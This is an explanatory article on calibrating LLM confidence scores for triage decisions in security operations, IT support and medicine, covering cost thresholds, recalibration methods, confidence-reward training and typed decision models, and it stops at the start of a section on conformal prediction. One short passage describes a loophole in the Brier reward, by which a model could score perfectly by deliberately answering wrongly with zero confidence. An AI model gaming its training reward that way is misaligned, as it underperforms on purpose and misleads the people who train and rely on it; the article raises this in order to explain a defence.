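# Calibrated Uncertainty for AI Verdicts in High-Volume Triage

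## What a confidence score on a triage verdict is supposed to mean

Triage is the sorting of incoming cases by urgency when more arrive than people can attend to. Emergency departments triage patients, IT help desks triage tickets, and security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers for break-ins, triage alerts from their detection software. Large language models (LLMs) now do part of this work. For each case, the model returns a verdict, such as malicious or benign, and often a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software compares the score with a threshold, and the result can determine whether a person ever looks at the case. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a pipeline that closes an alert if the verdict is "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more. Whether that rule is good depends on what 0.7 means and how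 serious a mistake would be.

### Ten thousand alerts a day

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and its analysts can read 2,000 of them. Of the 10,000, 100 are real attacks, so the base rate of danger is 1%. The volume is realistic. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a SOC that handles nearly 1 million events a quarter, or roughly 11,000 a day, and estimates that an analyst spends about an hour on each alert. At that pace, reading all 10,000 would take 1,250 people on eight-hour shifts. The SOC therefore needs a way to choose which 8,000 alerts go unread each day.

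The system can release an alert (close it without human review), flag it for urgent review, or defer it to ordinary review. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, use these terms for patients. They count flags as well as deferrals as human review, because a flagged patient also takes a doctor's time, and treating flags as automated would understate a hospital's workload. Only release skips human review, so most of the harm from wrong scores comes from releases.

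### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often verdicts with that score are right, so 90% of the verdicts given 90% confidence should be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is a property of a population of verdicts. A single verdict is either right or wrong, so checking the 90% requires collecting many such verdicts and finding out what the cases really were.

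Suppose the SOC does this for one day's alerts, and the model only ever uses three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,000 | 5,880 | 98% | 1 point |
| 90% | 3,000 | 2,550 | 85% | 5 points |
| 70% | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the fourth column against the first. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here fall below it, so the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by each point's share of the verdicts: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.1 points, or 0.031.

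The ECE changes with the choice of bins. It also comes out above zero for a perfectly calibrated model because of chance in a finite sample, so Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, divide each measured ECE by the value that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get. The ECE is also easy to game. The model in the table is right 90.3% of the time overall, so its ECE would be zero if it attached 90.3% to every verdict.

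This trick worsens the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The score is 0.076 for the table and 0.088 with the constant 90.3%, so it ranks the two models in the opposite order from the ECE. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Replacing the three stated levels with the true shares of right verdicts (98%, 85% and 60%) brings the ECE to zero but lowers the Brier score only to 0.074. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from right and wrong verdicts that have the same score, and relabelling the levels cannot separate them.

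### Discrimination

The same problem is clearest when a model labels every alert "1% dangerous". If 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, the labels are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they give analysts no reason to open one alert before another. Analysts who read 2,000 alerts at random would find about 20 attacks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves the general result that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has zero calibration error, because it puts every case into one bin whose average confidence equals its accuracy. The paper also shows that calibration depends on the mix of cases as well as the score, so a score can be calibrated over the full set and badly off on one topic or level of difficulty within it.

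The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank cases. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The model in the table scores 0.81. We can also compute AUROC for danger, as the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless alert. The two figures can differ for the same model.

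A real model has come very close to the constant case. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, asked several LLMs to sort support tickets into eight queues and state their confidence. When its prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, returned 1.000 for all 1,000 test tickets and got 45.9% of them right. Gupta then fitted a correction on separate labelled tickets, which turned every 1.000 into 0.480. The ECE fell from 0.541 to 0.021, but the AUROC stayed at 0.500 because every ticket still had the same score, so the score was no help in choosing which tickets to check.

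A model can also rank cases correctly while getting their probabilities badly wrong. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that predicts a 7% risk for one patient and 1% for another, when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. Such a model would work well if analysts read the 2,000 alerts with the highest scores, because only the order matters for that. It would be dangerous if software closed every alert below a fixed probability, because the probabilities then matter too, and this model's are far too low.

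People check the calibration of scores less often than their ranking. The medical paper *Calibration* cites several systematic reviews of clinical prediction models that found this. LLM developers seem to be no better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

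### When closing a case pays

Confidence in a verdict is different from the probability that a case is dangerous, and the two are easy to confuse when a tool displays a single "confidence" column. "Malicious" at 90% confidence means a 90% chance of danger, while "benign" at 90% means a 10% chance. With more than two labels, the conversion needs extra information. The malware study *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) lets an LLM answer malicious, suspicious or benign. With those labels, "benign" at 70% leaves 30% to divide between the other two in unknown proportion. The measures above also fail to separate missed attacks from false alarms when they are computed only on whether verdicts were right or wrong. In the table, 120 of the verdicts at 99% confidence were wrong. If those are all harmless alerts marked malicious, analysts waste some hours. If half are attacks marked benign, the SOC has missed most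 of its attacks in the bin it trusted most.

The decision to close a case turns on the probability of danger, *p*. Let *R* be the cost of a review and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that reviewers never err. Releasing the case costs *p* × *M* on average. Reviewing it costs *R*, whatever it turns out to be. Releasing is therefore cheaper only if

*p* < *R* / *M*.

The principle behind this is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities and a table of costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set it out for classifiers in general. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, derive a version that includes a human reviewer, for a model that predicts whether river water will be too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review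 at 1. The two verdicts therefore need different confidence cut-offs. A "safe" verdict should go to review once its chance of being wrong passes 1/100, but a "too warm" verdict can stand until that chance reaches 1/3, because a false alarm costs only 3.

In the SOC, suppose a review costs 50 and a missed attack costs 50,000. The system should then close an alert unread only if the chance of an attack is below 50 / 50,000, or 0.1%. Even with perfect calibration, an alert marked "benign, 98%" has a 2% chance of being an attack. Closing it costs 1,000 on average and reading it costs 50, so the system must not close it. Its risk is also twice the 1% base rate, which makes it more dangerous than an alert picked at random from the queue. Even the average alert is ten times too risky to close unread. A model justifies automatic closing here only if it can find alerts at least ten times safer than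 average, and only if its score is accurate at 99.9%, where very few attacks are available to check it against.

The rule can also be used to infer costs from a threshold. The analysts who worked with Khanna and colleagues were comfortable with automatic closing when 98% of the closed detections were benign. If each closed detection had a 2% chance of being malicious, the policy would be worthwhile only where a miss costs no more than 50 reviews, which may be true for them. Canale's threshold of 0.7, taken literally as a probability, would imply that a missed attack costs little more than three reviews. It is more natural to read the 0.7 as an adjustable setting.

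The escalation threshold shifts a little depending on how costs are counted and how reliable the reviewers are. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) counts the cost of an escalation only when the alert turns out harmless, so its threshold is the false-alarm cost divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss costs. With the paper's costs of 1 and 10, the threshold is 9.09%, far below the customary 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad. With costs of 50 and 50,000, it is 0.0999%, practically the same as the earlier threshold. Reviewers' mistakes raise the threshold because they make each review less useful. If analysts recognise only 80% of the attacks they read, it rises to 50 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 0.125%.

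Limited staff matter more, because when the rule sends more than 2,000 alerts to people who can read only 2,000, the SOC has to leave some worthwhile alerts unread. Yu and colleagues show that the best policy under such a limit is to review the cases with the largest expected saving first. If all misses cost the same and the reviewers are equally good on every case, this means reviewing alerts from most to least dangerous, which again depends on discrimination.

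None of this arithmetic works if *p* is inaccurate. Sharma and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial typed decision model, which returns probabilities over options supplied by the caller and writes no text. On phishing emails, they counted a missed attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the flagging threshold at 1/21, or 4.8%. The rule was correct, but Jev was underconfident. It gave nearly all legitimate mail a phishing probability above 4.8%, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails. Yet on every question in that part of the test, Jev's confidence ranked its own errors at least as well as any other typed model's confidence ranked that model's errors.

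### How much the model decides alone

Demanding more confidence before the model acts means that it handles fewer cases and makes fewer mistakes on them. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides alone, and selective risk is its error rate on those. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Gupta reports the points of such a curve for a simple non-LLM classifier that works from word frequencies, with costs of 0 for a correct routing, 1 for human triage and 5 for a wrong routing:

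| Confidence required | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 15.3% | 0.763 |
| 0.5 | 81.0% | 7.9% | 0.510 |
| 0.6 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.7 | 60.1% | 3.2% | 0.494 |
| 0.8 | 48.7% | 1.8% | 0.556 |
| 0.9 | 33.7% | 0.6% | 0.673 |

Under the cost rule, the software should route a ticket itself when its chance of being right is at least 80%, but the cheapest threshold in the table is 0.6. Subtracting each row from the next shows that the classifier was right on about 85% of tickets with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and about 73% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. This classifier was underconfident, so a score near 0.6 meant an 80% chance of being right. Using the formula's 0.8 as the threshold would have cost 18% more per ticket.

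The better a score separates correct answers from wrong ones (its discrimination), the fewer correct answers are discarded to lower the error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the LLM studies it reviews. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% with that score means discarding 52% of the correct answers.

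An overall error rate is not enough for triage. Suppose the SOC's model releases 8,000 alerts and 20 of them are attacks. Its selective risk is only 0.25%, but it has let through 20 of the day's 100 attacks. Li and colleagues therefore report both the danger rate among released cases (here 0.25%) and the share of dangerous cases released (here 20%). In money, the 20 misses cost 1,000,000, while reading all 8,000 alerts would have cost 400,000 if the SOC had had enough analysts to do it. *TRIAGE-CPG* averages the share of malware not cleared with the share of benign files cleared. The SOC would score about 80% on that measure, and a system that sent everything to review would score 50%. The average is useful for comparing models, but it weights a missed attack by class size, not by what the attack costs.

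### Where the number comes from

An LLM has no built-in gauge of whether its verdict is right, so designers take a score from one of four places. The simplest method is to have the model write a number next to its verdict, which researchers call verbalized confidence. The prompt shapes what that number means. For example, a prompt in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reserves 0.8 and above for verdicts that the evidence directly supports and suggests 0.5 to 0.7 where the evidence is thin. These scores rate the quality of the evidence, and nothing guarantees that they match how often the verdicts are right. The prompt also includes a warning that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation. This is sensible advice for the verdict, but if a threshold applied afterwards also accounts for the relative harm of these errors, the difference may be counted twice.

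Designers can also take the score from the model's token probabilities. An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate, so the probability of the word "benign" in the verdict can serve as a score. This score stops being informative when the model writes out its reasoning first. Khanna and colleagues found that once their model had written an analysis ending in "the detection is malicious", the label that followed had a probability close to 1, whether or not it was correct.

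Measuring agreement between samples avoids both problems but takes more computation. The system runs the same case several times with some randomness and counts how often it gets the same verdict. This assumes that variation in the output reflects real uncertainty about the case. The score is also coarse. Matta and colleagues draw 16 samples, so it moves in steps of about 6 percentage points, and a 0.1% threshold for closing a case falls between all 16 samples agreeing and one disagreeing.

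Finally, a second model can assess the first model's verdict. Khanna and colleagues trained one to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, then answer "correct" or "incorrect". They used the probability of "correct" as the confidence score. This method requires many labelled cases; their training set had 388,336 detections.

### Three positions

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what should close a case. Some would correct the score against labelled cases and then act on the cost threshold. Others trust individual scores less and want a certified error rate, a statistical bound on how often the automatic verdicts are wrong as a group. A third group would use something other than the model's confidence, such as fixed rules about which cases a model may close, or an estimate of whether the model or a person is more likely to be right. They disagree about whether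 LLM scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones well enough for a correction to help, and whether a correction or a bound still holds after the base rate changes. They also disagree about whether an organisation can ever collect enough confirmed attacks to check a claim about one alert in a thousand, and how reliably human reviewers catch the model's mistakes.

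## The case for correcting the score and acting on a threshold

People who would correct the score accept that LLMs report their confidence badly, but argue that the distortion is regular enough to measure and remove. If verdicts given 90% confidence were right 85% of the time last month, they will probably be right about 85% of the time next month, so software can replace the 90% with 85%. It can then apply the cost rule as written, closing an alert unread if its corrected probability of danger is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss.

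A cut-off found by trial, as in Gupta's cost table for support tickets, needs no probabilities, but it suits only one pair of costs. In a SOC, a missed break-in on a server full of customer records may cost a hundred times as much as one on a meeting-room display. Tuning a separate cut-off for each kind of machine would require enough confirmed attacks on each kind. With a corrected probability, the SOC fits one function to correct the score, and each owner sets a threshold from the ratio of their own two costs, changing only that threshold when the costs change.

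### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

The standard corrections fit a function from the raw score to the observed frequency, using labelled cases where someone has established the truth. Two of them work on the log-odds of the score, logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns log-odds back into a probability.

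Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number *T*:

*p* = σ(logit(*s*) / *T*)

A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, which reduces overconfidence, and a *T* below 1 pushes them away from 50%. For a model that chooses among several options, the method divides each option's log-score by *T* and converts the results back into probabilities that sum to 1, without changing which option scores highest.

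Platt scaling adds a shift:

*p* = σ(*A* × logit(*s*) + *B*)

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with *A* = 1/*T* and *B* = 0. When the score is a probability of danger, the shift *B* lets Platt scaling correct a model that overstates danger across the whole range. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it always leaves 50% at 50%.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that the fitted function *g* never decreases. It finds the *g* that minimises the sum of (*y* − *g*(*s*))² over the labelled cases, where *s* is the score and *y* is 1 or 0 for the true outcome. The solution is a step function. The algorithm sorts the cases by score, and wherever a group has a lower observed frequency than the adjacent lower-scoring group, it merges the two and assigns both the observed frequency of the merged group.

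Here is what each method does to the SOC's day of 10,000 verdicts from the calibration table:

| Stated confidence | Share right | Temperature (*T* = 1.23) | Platt (*A* = 0.93, *B* = −0.35) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 98% |
| 90% | 85% | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85% |
| 70% | 60% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 60% |

The temperature does badly at the 70% level because the same temperature applies to all three levels, and the model is more overconfident at 70% than at the other two. Isotonic regression matches every level exactly because it uses the observed frequencies, so with few labels it also reproduces their noise.

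Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) fitted a temperature for Jev on 50 labels, fewer than the 77 topics the model could choose from. Before the correction, answers at full confidence were right 97.5% of the time, and those with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 only 44%. The temperature cut the calibration error by a third. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for open LLMs on 100 to 500 labels per question. On a task with 20 kinds of banking request, the average calibration error fell from 0.223 to 0.088. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) used Platt scaling with about 190 labelled lung nodules at a time and halved the error. A common rule of thumb reserves isotonic regression for a thousand labels or more, because each step of the fitted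 function needs enough cases of its own.

These totals are misleading for triage, where only the number of labels near the threshold matters. The SOC should close an alert only if the chance of attack is below 0.1%. Suppose the model gives an alert a danger score of 0.05%, which looks safe enough to close. With a temperature of 1.23, the corrected figure is 0.21%, so the alert should go to an analyst. The raw score would have to be below about 0.02% for the corrected figure to fall under the threshold. But the temperature came from verdicts with 70% to 99% confidence, and those labels are no evidence that it holds so far outside that range.

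Isotonic regression avoids this extrapolation but can fail more dangerously. Suppose its lowest step holds 500 labelled alerts and the true attack rate among such alerts is 0.2%, twice the threshold. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no attacks. If it contains none, the method would estimate the probability of an attack as exactly zero, which would justify closing every similar alert, however harmful a missed attack would be.

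All three corrections also describe the mix of cases that supplied the labels, and they go out of date when the base rate moves.

### Why these corrections leave the ranking alone

Each of these functions is monotone, so an alert with a higher raw danger score than another never gets a lower corrected score. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature and Platt scaling leave a two-label model's AUROC unchanged (provided *A* is positive). Isotonic regression can change it a little by creating ties. With more than two labels, temperature scaling can slightly reorder cases, but nothing in the method makes the new order better.

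Closing every alert with a corrected score below 0.1% is therefore the same as closing every alert below some raw score. The correction shows where on the risk-coverage curve the system should operate, but it doesn't change the curve.

Supporters of correction can answer that part of a bad ranking comes from pooling cases that need different corrections. Suppose a danger score of 5% means a 1% chance of attack for reported emails and a 20% chance for unusual logins. A pooled correction gives both groups the same probability, while separate corrections rank the logins first. Evidence from Jev suggests that such differences are common. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), an audit of early research on Jev and similar systems, reports a test on spotting misbehaviour by AI models. Jev's calibration error was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled but 0.168 on the median benchmark, because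 errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the pooled figure. Separate corrections require a separate labelled set for every kind of alert.

Another way to improve the ranking is to get more information out of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that reversing a list of 20 options changed the answer on about a third of the items, averaged over eleven open LLMs. They then asked each question 20 times, rotating the list so that every option appeared in every position, and averaged the log-probabilities. With this averaging, reversing the list changed 14% of answers on the banking task, and accuracy there rose by 7.2 points. Rescaling the first answer's score could not have produced these improvements. The method needs 20 readings per question, although they show that the system can often stop early.

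### Training for better confidence

A correctness judge, such as the second model that Khanna and colleagues trained, can correct more than a temperature can because it uses the case as well as the score. It can learn that the verdict model is unreliable on, say, encoded scripts, and lower the confidence for those cases even when the raw scores are high. This can fix a poor ranking of verdicts by confidence. However, that judge used thousands of times as many labels as a temperature needs. An organisation that replaces its verdict model also has to check the judge again, since the new model will make different mistakes.

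Developers can also train the verdict model itself to state honest confidence, by rewarding it with a proper scoring rule. Suppose a verdict has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*. The Brier penalty is (1 − *c*)² if the verdict is right and *c*² if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

−[*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²] = −(*c* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *c*, and the first is largest when *c* = *p*, so the model scores best on average by stating the true probability. If *p* is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.294 for stating 0.99. A reward of +*c* for a right verdict and −*c* for a wrong one does not have this property, though it looks just as natural. Its expected value is *c*(2*p* − 1), so a model that is right 51% of the time would score best by stating *c* = 1.

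The Brier reward also has a loophole. A model that states its true chance of success, *p*, earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which reaches its maximum of zero when *p* is either 1 or 0. It could therefore get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. To prevent this, *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate reward for correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point on top of the Brier term, the model's expected reward becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises only with accuracy.

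In CALIBER, the model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates whether that answer is right. On a maths benchmark, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best method that uses a single estimate. A triage system might use the early estimate to skip the automated investigation and send cases the model is unlikely to solve straight to people, but Finlay and colleagues tested only maths and question answering.

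Such training works less well than the formula suggests, because of where it starts. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. The wrong answers, too, mostly had high confidence. Reinforcement learning tries out values the model already tends to produce and strengthens those that earn more. A model that nearly always says 0.95 rarely tries 0.3, so it seldom gets the chance to learn that 0.3 would have paid better. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the training signal for each confidence value is

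π × (*u* − *J*)

where π is how often the model states that value, *u* is the value's expected reward and *J* is the model's current average reward. If one value takes up 99% of the samples, the signals for all values together have a total size of at most 0.02, even when that value is far from the truth.

The effect shows after training. One model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model first on its own answers, relabelled with a wide spread of confidence values, so that the reinforcement learning has low values to work with. On maths benchmarks, the results for the same 8-billion-parameter model were:

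| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 |
| Brier and accuracy reward | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| Fine-tuning first, then the same reward | 0.086 | 0.863 |

The AUROC results suggest that training can improve the ranking, which a monotone correction cannot do. The evidence is not entirely consistent, though, because the paper also reports that AUROC did not rise during the reward training. On subjects outside maths, the two steps together also cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.182, but AUROC rose only from 0.657 to 0.713.

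Maths also has the advantage that software can check every answer. In triage, a SOC finds out slowly whether a verdict was right, and mostly for alerts that somebody read, so a model trained on its records would get little feedback about the alerts it closed.

### ConfTriage

ConfTriage, posted in August 2026, combines these ideas in a complete system. It decides whether a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan, is likely to be cancer. A template turns radiologists' ratings of the nodule's margin, texture, shape and so on, together with its size and location, into one sentence. An LLM reads the sentence and states a confidence *c*, which the system treats as a raw score for malignancy. The remaining steps are

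ℓ = logit(*c*)

*p* = σ(*A*ℓ + *B*)

defer if |*p* − ½| < τ

Islam and colleagues set τ at 0.28, so the LLM's verdict stands as "benign" when the corrected probability of malignancy is 22% or less and as "malignant" when it is 78% or more. Cases in between are deferred to a second model, Certain-Net, a specialist neural network trained on scan images. No person reviews them.

On 955 nodules, the combined system had an F1 score of 88.22% (F1 combines the share of cancers caught with the share of cancer verdicts that are right) and an AUC, or AUROC for danger, of 0.92. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.085 to 0.042. With the threshold τ unchanged, it also raised the share of cases the LLM decided from 65.5% to 76.5% and increased F1 slightly.

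The correction did less than these figures suggest. The Brier score fell only from 0.1239 to 0.1230. Because Platt scaling is monotone, two suitable cut-offs on the raw confidence would have sent the same cases to the LLM within each test group. Certain-Net alone had a lower F1 than the combined system (0.864) but a higher AUC (0.933), so it ranked the nodules better. The LLM only saves runs of a network that the hospital still has to train and maintain.

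The input makes the LLM's task much easier, because the template describes ratings from a radiologist who has already examined the nodule. The "true" answers are also radiologists' ratings, unconfirmed by biopsy, so the LLM is partly predicting what radiologists will conclude from what they have already written down. When it received simple image statistics instead, its AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.580. Islam and colleagues also removed every nodule with a median malignancy rating exactly in the middle of the scale. Those are the cases a triage system most needs to recognise as uncertain. Of the remaining nodules, 55% counted as malignant, whereas most nodules found in screening are benign.

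At least three of the five LLMs in the study, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024, so stronger models might well do better, but they would not fix the choice of threshold. Centring the band on one half assumes that a missed cancer and a needless follow-up are equally bad. By the cost rule, clearing a patient at a 22% risk makes sense only if a missed cancer is less than about five times as bad as a review. Islam and colleagues chose τ as the point beyond which deferring more cases barely improved F1, without considering costs. A hospital could keep the Platt scaling and set a much lower limit for "benign", but far fewer cases would then qualify.

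The first of ConfTriage's two theorems guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the true error rate is at most the measured rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of test cases. With 191 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 8.9 points, so an average measured error of 13.1% gives an upper bound of about 22%. The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from the population the system will serve, and that the threshold was fixed beforehand. The study didn't fully meet either condition, because some patients had several nodules, and Islam and colleagues picked the threshold τ using predictions from all the test groups. The guarantee also counts missed cancers and false alarms as the same kind of error.

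The second theorem compares ConfTriage with an ideal system that knows each nodule's true probability of malignancy and uses the same backstop. ConfTriage's extra error is at most 2Δ plus the chance that the two systems disagree about whether to defer, where Δ is the average distance between the corrected score and the true probability. Islam and colleagues use the ECE as a measurable stand-in for Δ, which is a mistake if the score discriminates poorly. For example, a constant score of 55% would have an ECE of zero on these nodules, but its Δ would be 0.495 if the scans were enough to diagnose every nodule with certainty. The Brier score is a better guide because, by the identity behind the Brier reward, it equals the average squared distance from the true probability plus a constant. That average squared distance shrank by only 0.0009.

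### Typed decision models

Typed decision models are commercial products built on this position. TypeSafe, a company founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, opened early access to one such model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. A program sends Jev a "state", such as an alert or a patient record, and one or more questions with their possible answers. Jev returns a probability for each answer. A question can be a Choice from a list, a Score on an ordered scale, or a Noul, which is yes or no. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows the model triaging a support ticket about failed payouts. In 0.45 seconds, Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the ticket should go to the billing team, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer was requesting a refund.

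The probabilities are meant for software to act on, and the *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation lists "Confidence-gated routing" among the standard patterns. The price also suits high volumes. At $0.042 per million input tokens, a SOC could process 10,000 alerts a day, each 2,000 tokens long, for 84 cents.

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) calls TypeSafe's training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The name suggests a reward like the Brier reward, but TypeSafe has not published the reward, the training data or the architecture. The launch post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes discrimination, a different property.

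In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that no vendor can deliver calibrated probabilities for everyone. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive different mixes of email. Jev gives the same message the same probability at both, so its probabilities can be right on average for one company and wrong for the other. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them on local labels. The measurements support this recommendation. Jev was overconfident on Islam's banking messages and underconfident on Sharma and colleagues' phishing emails. In a crash-report study described by Tang and Zheng, its average probability for the labels was 4.8% when the true share was 2.7%, and recalibration cut the error by a factor of 3.3.

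Local recalibration also has to allow for the coarseness of Jev's scores, which come in steps of 0.01. The lowest score in 2.4 million answers was 0.01, so a SOC with a 0.1% threshold could close alerts only by treating all those at the lowest score as one block, after showing that the block as a whole was safe enough. The scores also depend on how the program words the question. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. For an open LLM, the sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from its first token. Jev is more consistent, but a correction fitted for "is this malicious?" may still be wrong for "is this harmless?".

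Open versions appeared within days. Some, such as JevLite, are small LLMs fine-tuned with a Brier term in the training objective. JevLite also applies a temperature. SemIf-4B and AnyJev use an existing LLM unchanged and read the probabilities it gives to the option labels. They let researchers ask how much of the benefit comes from the typed interface and how much from the underlying model.

Tang and Zheng examined 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September and found no independent accuracy advantage from the typed readout. Of the 27 papers that evaluate a model, 21 never compare it with the label probabilities of an ordinary LLM. The five that clearly do support this finding. In one, by Ren and colleagues, a model trained to write its answer had an AUROC of 0.950 when read through its label probabilities, against 0.972 for a matched typed model, and the two had the same calibration error.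 In another, by Yu and Yao, a special output layer and the standard one both had an accuracy of 0.761. An organisation that already runs an open LLM could therefore get much of the benefit by reading its label probabilities and fitting a temperature. Jev's clearest advantages in the audit are speed and cost, and it trails the strongest LLMs on harder tests, for example by 14.6 points in judging difficult pairs of answers. The evidence covers only one version of Jev in the first nine days after its release.

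The audit also covers systems that act on a threshold, which matter most for triage. In one, Jev judged AI-written answers and passed its less confident cases to GPT-6 Astra. The pair scored 92.5, against 93.1 for GPT-6 Astra alone, at 57% of the price. But thresholds chosen on one set of cases did not hold on new cases for every fallback model, and confidence was much less informative on adversarial inputs. A fallback also helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first model. In a study of grading against written criteria, when other LLMs judged the cases behind Jev's most confident errors, 96% of their verdicts repeated its wrong answer. The best combination of models gained at most 1.5 points on average over the best single judge.

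## The case for bounding the error rate of automatic verdicts

A corrected score is hardest to check near the threshold, where very few attacks are available as evidence. Some people would therefore pick a threshold that provably keeps the model's mistakes below a stated rate, instead of checking whether each probability is true. The model would abstain on the remaining cases and pass them to people. This needs only a score that ranks cases reasonably well and a set of labelled cases. It's easier to show that a batch of 8,000 closed alerts contains few attacks than to show that one particular alert has a 0.05% chance of being an attack.

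### From Chow's rule to selective classification

The idea goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should refuse to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for a refusal. If the most likely label has probability *p*, giving that label has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer only if *p* is at least 1 − *d*. If the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of that for an error, the system needs at least 90% confidence to answer. The rule for closing alerts is the same, but with different penalties for missed attacks and false alarms.

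Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. Selective classification, which El-Yaniv and Wiener formalized in 2010, pairs a classifier with a selector that determines which cases the classifier answers. Later methods rank cases by any confidence score and use labelled cases to find a threshold that keeps the error rate on the answered cases below a target.

The price is abstention, and a weak model has to abstain a lot. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of cases and the target is α. Even with a perfect ranking, which sends only wrong verdicts to people, the share *a* that it hands over must satisfy (μ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) ≤ α, so

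*a* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

A model that is wrong 24% of the time must hand over at least 15.6% of its cases to reach a 10% error rate on the rest. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this limit to explain why certification often fails. The best of three methods found a threshold it could certify in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. None of those 80 exceeded its target on the test data, while heuristic abstention rules, which have no guarantee, exceeded theirs in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

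### Split conformal prediction

The most common way to get such a guarantee is split conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels for each case. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out in three steps:

1. For each of *n* labelled cases the model has not seen, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. High scores mean bad mistakes.
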